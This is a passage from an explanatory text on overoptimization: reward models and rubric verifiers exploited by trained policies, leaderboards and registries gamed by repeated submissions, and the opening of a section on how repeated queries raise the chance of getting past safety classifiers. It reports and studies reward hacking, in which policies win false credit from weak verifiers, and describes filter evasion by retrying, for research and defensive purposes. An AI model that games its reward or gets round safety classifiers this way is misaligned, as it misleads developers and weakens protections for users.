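For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The next table continues the example. Its last column is d, the square root of the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues use to measure distance.

| n | Gain in score | Gain in quality | KL (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
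| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 | 2.43 |

The gain in quality stays close to 0.93 times d throughout. Under these assumptions, a developer who samples more answers gets a smaller improvement than the scores indicate, but never a worse result. Real reward models often do worse, so at least one of the assumptions must fail.

### When rare errors dominate

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 contains a pattern that adds 20 points to its score without making it any better. The chance that at least one of n answers contains the pattern is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, the same formula that gave the chance of a false acceptance after repeated tries. That chance is 1.6 percent for 16 answers and 63 percent for 1,000. An answer with the pattern almost always gets the highest score, but its quality is usually ordinary. The average gain in quality therefore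 falls from about 1.23 units at n = 16 to about 0.97 at n = 1,000, while the average gain in score rises from under 3 to over 14.

With a fixed bonus of 20 points, still more sampling would eventually find good answers that also contain the pattern. With a heavy-tailed error, more sampling would not lead back to good answers, because there is always a larger error to find. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. If the tail shrinks faster than this, the error is light-tailed.

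*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed error can eliminate the quality gained by selecting high-scoring answers. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises. This happens because a huge score is far more likely to come from ordinary quality plus an enormous error than from good quality plus a large error.

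Limiting the KL divergence does not prevent a policy from raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², so that errors above 1,000 points occur once in a million answers. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than a twentieth of that for best-of-16, and 99 percent of its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed error some policy can reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero. They do not prove that training would find such a policy, and they think it more likely that training would increase the score and the divergence together.

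Chi-squared divergence handles this case better than KL. It sums (P − Q)²/Q over all answers, so it gives much more weight to large increases in the probability of rare answers. In the example, it is about 100 for the policy with the rare errors and about 7 for best-of-16, which reverses the order under KL. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post that grew into Kwa and colleagues' paper, Cassidy Laidlaw later used chi-squared divergence to prove a limit on the gap between proxy and true reward.

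If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality rises without limit as the developer loosens the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best such text 1 percent of the time would have increased KL divergence by over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

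Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main reason that quality falls in practice. A more likely reason is that the independence assumption fails. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Such an error grows as optimization moves the answers away from those that people compared.

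### The 2022 curves

Measuring this effect with people would require an enormous number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

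The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization: raising a proxy score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The worked example with normal errors corresponds to a best-of-n curve where a is about 0.93 and b is zero.

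For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b). The whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak, because d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The decline is gradual in both cases, so a developer who stops somewhat late keeps most of the benefit.

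Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They are less sure of the other formula near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Larger reward models held up better under optimization. In the best-of-n experiments, with the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, a could stay the same for every size while b shrank as size increased. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Enlarging the policy made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same distance.

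KL divergence from the starting model is not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more of it for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the reward model's score nor the score it is meant to predict.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model's labels but not how those labels differ from what people want.

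### Whether the curves hold for newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

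They wanted to know how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. Their theory gives an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among answers, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows with √K, which matches the early part of the 2022 curves. Once K passes the other term, further optimization cannot raise the limit, because the labels contain too little information about which answers are best.

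The measured peaks rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation between peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A formula using ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. They did not train any policies or use human ratings.

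Many developers now use a language model as the judge instead of a model that returns only a score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes for stories, used it to train smaller judges, then trained policies on the smaller judges' preferences. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better story, and others gave only the verdict.

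With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 302-point gap normally means the stronger player wins about 85 percent of the time. By then the policy was slightly worse than one rated 542 that had been trained with an untrained judge of the same kind.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when a policy optimizes against it. Loan Prospector likewise did very well on old loans that nobody had adjusted to satisfy it. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the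 cause of the difference. A smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

The problem also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline at high KL divergence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds evidence for best-of-n that does not depend on a gold model. The share of correct answers to school math problems rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

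Together these results make it likely that the rise and fall is a general feature of optimizing against learned scores. The constants from 2022 are much less likely to hold in other settings. The policies in these experiments are small by current standards, and none of the experiments tested a leading laboratory's own reward model.

### Tests and rubrics instead of a reward model

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with an exact check, such as the known answer to a math problem. If the check never passes a wrong answer, more attempts can only help. In Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37 percent of the problems, and an exact check would have found a correct answer to all of those. Selecting answers by the average score of five reward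 models found a correct one for only 10 percent of the problems.

Exact checks exist only where someone can define a correct result in advance. A test suite for code comes close, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests left out. Medical advice and scientific explanations usually have no such test, so developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the drug's main side effect". A language model acting as verifier marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met.

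Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. They used a cheap verifier, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and counted how many all three panel members rejected:

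| Verifier | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of what the medical policy was gaining under the weak verifier was false credit. The verifier often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic. The stronger verifier made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

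A better verifier solved only part of the problem. When the panel judged medical answers with the rubric, it rated the policy trained with the strong verifier above the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, it rated the original model higher on 78.4 percent. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9 percent penalized errors or other faults, so a rubric score can be accurate and still mislead, like the payday balance in the Minnesota loan.

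The reference panel could share some of the verifiers' blind spots. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in the judge. They can then see when a policy starts to exploit it, although a planted bias may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

### Combining several judges

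Averaging the scores of several reward models should help, because an answer that exploits one model's mistake may not fool the others. But models that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56.

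In the worked example, four fully independent judges would raise the quality gain from best-of-16 from 1.25 units to 1.58. If the four were equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges, the gain would rise to 1.37. In that case the overstatement would change more than the quality gain, falling from 1.25 to 0.91.

Afrin and Shihab found the same imbalance on the math problems. Using five judges instead of one cut the overstatement of the winning score by 0.107 but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on a plain average. The policy that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so a stronger one might give different results.

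A developer can use disagreement among the judges as a warning only for errors that the judges do not share. If every judge overrates long answers, they will agree and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such a shared error from the judges' scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

### Retraining on fresh labels

As optimization changes the policy's answers, the original comparisons become less relevant. Developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their 2022 formula to estimate the benefit. They estimated that dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the final quality, so a second round adds 0.69 b·d, a third adds another 0.41 b·d and a fourth another 0.29 b·d. They did not test the estimate's assumption that a and b stay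 the same in every round.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models and a gold model in place of people. In the first round, quality collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high distances, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

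Training on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds fell short of this with the smallest models but came closer with larger ones.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice. A policy that had already overoptimized usually failed to recover with further training, even with a better reward model. Retraining the reward model is therefore more useful before the policy overoptimizes. Each round also needs new human labels, which are the main expense.

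### Knowing when to stop

If quality rises and then falls, a developer could stop at the peak. As a precaution, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward during training, based on the model's KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the quality achieved at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

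The proxy score does not show when actual performance peaks. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training reward was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as training succeeds. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The result is promising, but the researchers trained each configuration only once.

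A stopping point is easier to find for best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. A developer with true ratings for a modest set of answers can therefore estimate the best n and use it from then on. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests that the useful amount of KL divergence grows at most with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Since KL divergence for best-of-n grows with ln n, ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about ten times as many samples.

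Other methods try to make longer optimization safe. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies a pessimistic correction to the scores. With this correction, accuracy on the math problems kept improving as the number of samples grew. For rubrics, *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the policy is never trained on the same rubric twice. The paper tests this method by grading the policy's answers every 20 steps with a stronger judge that is not used in training.

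## Leaderboards and registries that accept repeated entries

Leaderboards and registries affect everyone who relies on them, whereas a developer who overoptimizes against a reward model mostly damages its own product. A leaderboard ranks AI systems by their test scores, and a registry lists those that are accepted. The submitters are again people and firms, who gain customers or prestige from a high rank or a listing.

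These gatekeepers usually accept many entries from the same submitter because developers need feedback to improve their systems. But repeated entry can also raise a score without improving the system. Each score reveals a little about the hidden test, which the submitter can use in the next entry. Scores also depend partly on luck, and the submitter can keep the highest one.

### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

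*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies contests like those hosted by the company Kaggle, which publishes test questions, such as photos to classify, but keeps the answers secret. A team submits a list of answers, and a public leaderboard shows how well the list scored.

If a leaderboard shows exact scores, a team can learn the answers to a yes/no test one at a time. Changing a single answer raises the score if the new answer is right and lowers it otherwise. With 4,001 submissions, a team could learn every answer to a 4,000-question test without knowing anything about the subject.

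Blum and Hardt describe an attack that works much sooner. The team submits many random lists of answers and keeps those that score above 50 percent. It then answers each question the way most of the kept lists did. Each kept list beat 50 percent only by luck, but the vote combines those small gains into a higher score.

Suppose 4,000 yes/no questions count toward the score, as in Blum and Hardt's simulation, and a team submits 1,000 lists of random answers. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. About 500 of the lists beat 50 percent, with an average score of 50.6 percent. On any one question, about 253 of those 500 lists are right, give or take 11, so their majority answer is right about 61 percent of the time. On new questions, the team would still get only half right.

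The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. In this example, 100 submissions would add 3.6 percentage points and 1,000 would add 11.

Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and used separate questions for the final ranking. The separate questions protect the final result, but public leaderboard scores can still be too high.

The same thing can happen to an honest researcher. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who keeps a holdout set, which is data reserved for checking results. None of the 10,000 variables in the data was related to the outcome. The analyst chose 500 variables that seemed to predict the outcome in both the training data and the holdout set, then combined them into one model. The model appeared to be right over 63 percent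 of the time on the holdout set, although no model could have truly done better than 50 percent. The result was inflated because the analyst used the same holdout set to choose the variables and to test the model.

### The Ladder's rule

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. The organizer chooses a step size η. When a submission arrives, the Ladder measures its error rate on the hidden questions and applies this rule:

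- If the new error is lower than the last reported error by more than η, report the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, report the old figure again.

With a step of one percentage point, six submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured error | Must be below | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.34% | no limit yet | 25% |
| 2 | 24.67% | 24% | 25% |
| 3 | 23.81% | 24% | 24% |
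| 4 | 24.40% | 23% | 24% |
| 5 | 23.12% | 23% | 24% |
| 6 | 22.68% | 23% | 23% |

Submission 4 was worse than submission 3 and submission 5 was better, but the team sees 24 percent for both, so it can no longer tell which small changes helped on the hidden questions. Since the error can't fall below zero, a team can see at most about 100 different scores with this step size, even if it submits a million lists.

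Blum and Hardt use this to limit how far the reported score can be from the true quality of the team's best entry. With a suitable step size, the worst error is, up to a constant,

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's limit grows very slowly with the number of submissions. On a test with 4,000 questions, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises the limit by only about 13 percent, whereas under ordinary scoring it makes the random-list attack about ten times as effective.

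The guarantee is weak for a test of this size, though. With 1,000 submissions, the expression comes to about 0.16, or 16 percentage points, which is more than the attack gains under ordinary scoring. The Ladder did much better in simulation. When Blum and Hardt ran a version of the attack adapted to work better against the Ladder, the reported score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of the random lists.

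The simulation used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. A new entry must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two entries and n is the number of questions. This threshold is about one standard error, so it shrinks when the two entries make nearly the same mistakes.

Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition but does not test how well the rule stops abuse.

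A team can get around the rule by opening several accounts, since each account has its own record of past scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed to keep the error within a given limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a team has ten accounts, the test would need to be about ten times as long.

### A holdout set that researchers can reuse

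Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, is for analysts who want to check many findings against the same holdout set. The analyst can look at the training data freely but can reach the holdout set only through the software, which works as follows:

1. The analyst proposes a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The software calculates it on both the training data and the holdout set.
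3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the software adds a little random noise, the analyst gets the training result back.
4. If they differ by more, the analyst gets the holdout result with some noise added, and the software deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and a model is 70 percent accurate on the training data. If its holdout accuracy is 68 percent, the analyst sees 70 percent and learns only that the result roughly holds up. If its holdout accuracy is 55 percent, the analyst sees a figure near 55 percent and uses up one unit of the budget.

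Only failed checks reveal much about the holdout set, so only they count against the budget. The number of checks the set can support grows exponentially with its size, provided the budget for failures grows more slowly than the square of that size.

In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables were weakly related to the outcome, the analyst could still find a good model. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings than their proof requires, so the simulation supports the method but not the exact guarantee.

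### Private variants on a chatbot leaderboard

A leaderboard that keeps collecting new questions has no fixed set of answers to leak. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, works this way. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. Luck still affects the scores because each one depends on a limited number of votes.

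Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model on the site under anonymous names and then published only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when the site's separate leaderboard for images was included. Reka, a smaller company, had one, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

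This is best-of-n selection, except that a company chooses among models instead of software choosing among answers. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit but report it inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text.

They also ran a small experiment on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

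LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

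A rough calculation supports the operator's claim about luck. If a model faces equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, 3,000 votes give its score a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 10 about 10 points. To gain 50 or 100 points, a company would need variants that actually differ in how much voters like them.

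LMArena approves of companies finding their best model this way. But a variant can suit the site's voters without being better for other uses, and a company that enters only once cannot select for such a variant. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two different variants is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so such differences probably matter.

Private testing also gives companies data. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the leaderboard. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not measure the gain on the leaderboard.

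The two sides also disagree about access. LMArena notes that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and lets any developer test as many variants as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew they could do this. Both could be right, since an open policy is of little use to developers who don't know about it.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, instead lets developers test multiple variants, see the results privately, and withdraw a variant during testing. If a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

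Collecting new votes after a company has chosen its model is a good way to correct for a lucky score, but it does not correct for the company choosing a model to suit these voters. Without the attempt history, readers still cannot tell whether a model was a company's only entry or the best of 27.

### Resubmitting until a registry says yes

Luck is a bigger problem when a single pass earns permanent admission. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, studied registries of agent skills, which are folders of instructions, and sometimes programs, that an AI agent reads when a task calls for them. One public directory advertises more than 276,000 skills. Many skills do not help, so some registries list a skill only after testing an agent with and without it.

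In Chettupalli and Dingari's design, an agent tries each exam task both with the submitted skill and without it. Each exam uses new tasks, which software generates from a random number that nobody knew when the author submitted the skill. An author therefore learns nothing useful about the next exam's tasks from the last one, but can still resubmit a useless skill until it passes by chance.

The exam works like a series of bets that the skill helps. The registry starts with an imaginary stake of $1, which grows when the agent does better with the skill and shrinks when it does worse. If the skill is useless, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/a dollars is at most a. A registry that accepts a 5 percent risk of admitting a useless skill can admit a skill once the stake reaches $20, without fixing the number of tasks in advance.

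A 5 percent limit for each exam does not protect the registry from authors who keep resubmitting. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulation, a useless skill passed within 5 attempts 12.7 percent of the time and within 20 attempts 42.4 percent of the time. Both figures fit the repeated-trial formula from the mortgage example, with a chance of about 2.7 percent on each try.

### Why the error levels must have a finite total

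Chettupalli and Dingari prove that this problem affects any gate whose exams are independent and fixed in advance. Let sₖ be the chance that a certain useless skill passes exam k. An author who keeps submitting it will eventually pass with probability

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

If every sₖ is at least some fixed positive number, however small, the product shrinks toward zero and the author eventually succeeds. To keep the total risk at 5 percent or less, the sₖ must add up to no more than ln(1/0.95), about 0.051, over all possible attempts.

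If the registry instead sets error levels for its exams that add up to 5 percent, the chance of at least one error is at most 5 percent however many versions the author submits, because that chance is never more than the sum of the separate chances. This holds even if the author uses the results of earlier exams to write the next version.

The levels must fall fast enough with each attempt that their sum stays finite. Levels of 0.03/k fall toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. Levels of 0.0304/k² sum to about 0.05, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, or about 1.645.

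The next table shows how these levels work. Its last column gives roughly how many tasks a helpful skill needs to pass at each level, based on the median helpful skill in a public benchmark.

| Attempt | Error level | Total of levels so far | Risk so far with 5% every time | Tasks needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 3.04% | 5% | 57 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 3.80% | 10% | 80 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 4.14% | 14% | 93 |
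| 5 | 0.12% | 4.45% | 23% | 110 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 4.71% | 40% | 133 |
| 20 | 0.0076% | 4.85% | 64% | 155 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 4.97% | 99% | 208 |

Chettupalli and Dingari use levels that fall a little more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.6. With that shared budget, the useless skill in their simulation passed within 20 attempts 2.4 percent of the time.

### What honest authors pay

An honest author may also need several attempts, for example because the first version contains a mistake. By then the registry demands stronger evidence. The number of tasks needed at level a is roughly

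ln(1/a) / K

where K measures how much evidence each task provides that the skill helps. For the median helpful skill, K is about 0.061. At a flat 5 percent, the skill would need about 49 tasks. With the levels in the table, it needs 57 on the first attempt and 133 on the tenth. The level falls by a factor of 100 between those two attempts, but the number of tasks only a little more than doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the level.

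The registry can lower the average price by spending more of its budget on the attempts at which honest authors usually succeed. If πₖ is the share of honest authors whose first helpful version is their kth, Chettupalli and Dingari prove that the average extra cost is at least about H/K tasks, where

H = Σ πₖ ln(1/πₖ)

This is the entropy of the number of attempts, which measures how unpredictable that number is. If every honest author succeeded on the first attempt, H would be zero, and the registry could assign its whole 5 percent to that attempt without requiring extra tasks. If each new version instead had a one-in-three chance of being the first helpful one, authors would need three attempts on average, and the minimum would be about 31 extra tasks. The levels of 0.0304/k² would require about 35 from these authors, so the simple rule is close to the best possible.

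The theorem covers only gates that fix their exams in advance, so a registry that carried evidence over from one version to the next might do better. It also counts only the exam that a helpful version passes, and useless versions can take much more testing. In one group of live tests with the model Claude Haiku 5.5, the gate admitted two helpful skills after 28 and 52 tasks, but took 186 to 209 tasks to reject each placebo, a text written to have no effect.

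Protection against resubmission may add little to a large registry's costs, because the registry also has to limit the share of useless skills among all those it admits. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, once a registry had run 50 exams, that limit was almost always the stricter requirement. Protection against resubmission then changed the cost of a successful exam by less than half a percent. New registries, and those that control only each skill's own attempts, bear the full added cost.

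The main practical weakness, shared with the Ladder, is that the registry has to recognize when two submissions are versions of one skill. It compares the author's account, the type of task and the text, but an author who returns under a new identity gets a new 5 percent. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest checking identities or requiring a deposit.

### How resubmission lowers a conference's standard

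Academic conferences usually judge each submission afresh, by the same standard. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models what happens if authors can resubmit rejected papers as often as they like. In the model, authors know how good their papers are, but reviewers make random errors. Each author can try a prestigious conference or send the paper to a venue that accepts everything.

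Let acceptance at the prestigious conference be worth V times as much as the safe venue, and let each round of delay reduce the value of any acceptance to a fraction η of what it was. If the conference accepts a paper with probability P each round, then submitting until acceptance is worth

V × P / (1 − η(1 − P))

The safe venue is worth 1, so authors should try the conference if

P > (1 − η) / (V − η)

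With V = 3 and η = 0.8, a paper is worth submitting if its chance of acceptance is above 1 in 11. An author whose paper has a 10 percent chance in each round will therefore keep submitting it until the conference accepts it, which takes ten rounds on average.

The conference's effective standard is the quality of the weakest paper that is still worth submitting. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the announced standard and the effective one the resubmission gap. If each paper gets one review with normally distributed errors, the gap depends only on V, η and the size of the errors:

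| V | η | Lowest chance worth trying | Gap, in standard deviations of reviewer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 16.7% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 9.1% | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.4% | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.5% | 2.58 |

The gap between a conference's announced standard and its actual one grows with the conference's prestige and authors' patience. To keep out papers below a certain quality, a conference must therefore announce a higher standard than it wants. It eventually accepts every paper that authors choose to submit, but may reject most of them in any one round. Lowering the standard to reduce rejections would attract weaker papers, whose authors would also resubmit until they were accepted.

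In this model, delay discourages people from submitting the weakest papers. As η approaches 1, the lowest chance of acceptance that makes submitting worthwhile approaches zero. A free automated gatekeeper that returns decisions in seconds is close to that extreme, so if its decisions are noisy and don't depend on past attempts, almost any entry is worth resubmitting.

Zhang and colleagues also tested some remedies. Limiting resubmissions does not change which papers are worth submitting, because the author faces the same choice each round, but it does stop some weak papers from being resubmitted until they are accepted by luck. Requiring authors to include past reviews can reduce reviewers' workload without lowering the conference's quality, though the benefit was sometimes small and the analysis was preliminary. Better reviews helped much more than extra reviews, and asking for more than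 three per paper rarely improved the results.

Real authors often misjudge their own papers. When Zhang and colleagues included this in their simulations, fewer authors held back weak papers, so the conference had to either accept lower quality or do more reviewing.

### Revising papers for an AI reviewer

AI reviewers remove most of the wait for feedback. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where people and AI systems submit papers, receive quick AI reviews and revise. Resubmitted versions generally had higher median AI scores than first versions.

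The scores contain some information about quality. Given one paper that human experts accepted and one they rejected, the AI score would rank the accepted paper higher 78 percent of the time. But this figure does not show how accurate the score remains once authors revise their papers to raise it, and the platform measured the improvement with its own AI scores.

Two experiments in which AI systems revised papers give some idea of what improves. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), the average score of 30 human-written papers rose from 5.37 to 6.53 at their best revision. Scores from a separate AI reviewer also trended upward, so the gain was not just one reviewer's quirk, though both reviewers could favor polished writing. In *HLER* (2026), a system's revisions to 12 economics papers raised the AI reviewer's clarity score by 2.1 points out of 10 but its novelty score by only 0.3.

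## Safety classifiers open to repeated queries

A safety classifier is a model that reads requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, and blocks those it judges harmful, such as those seeking or giving help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It has to decide while the user waits, whereas a conference can take months to judge a paper. The user is the submitter and can try again seconds after a refusal. Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past the classifier, as the repeated-trial formula from the mortgage example implies. But honest users also try again when the classifier wrongly refuses their question, usually in different words, and the developer cannot tell them apart from users seeking harmful help.

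### What the filter reads

An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. This saves computation, because the main model doesn't have to answer blocked requests, but the classifier has to predict from the request alone whether the answer would be harmful. An output classifier checks the answer itself. It has the most information once the answer is complete, but waiting until then delays the response to the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore runs its output checks while the model is writing and cuts the answer off if it becomes harmful.

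An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together, which helps because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. For example, "about twice that amount" could refer to flour or to a poison.

However accurate a filter is, it protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month period when Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

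### Missed harm and wrong refusals

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off. A stricter cut-off stops more harmful requests and refuses more honest users.

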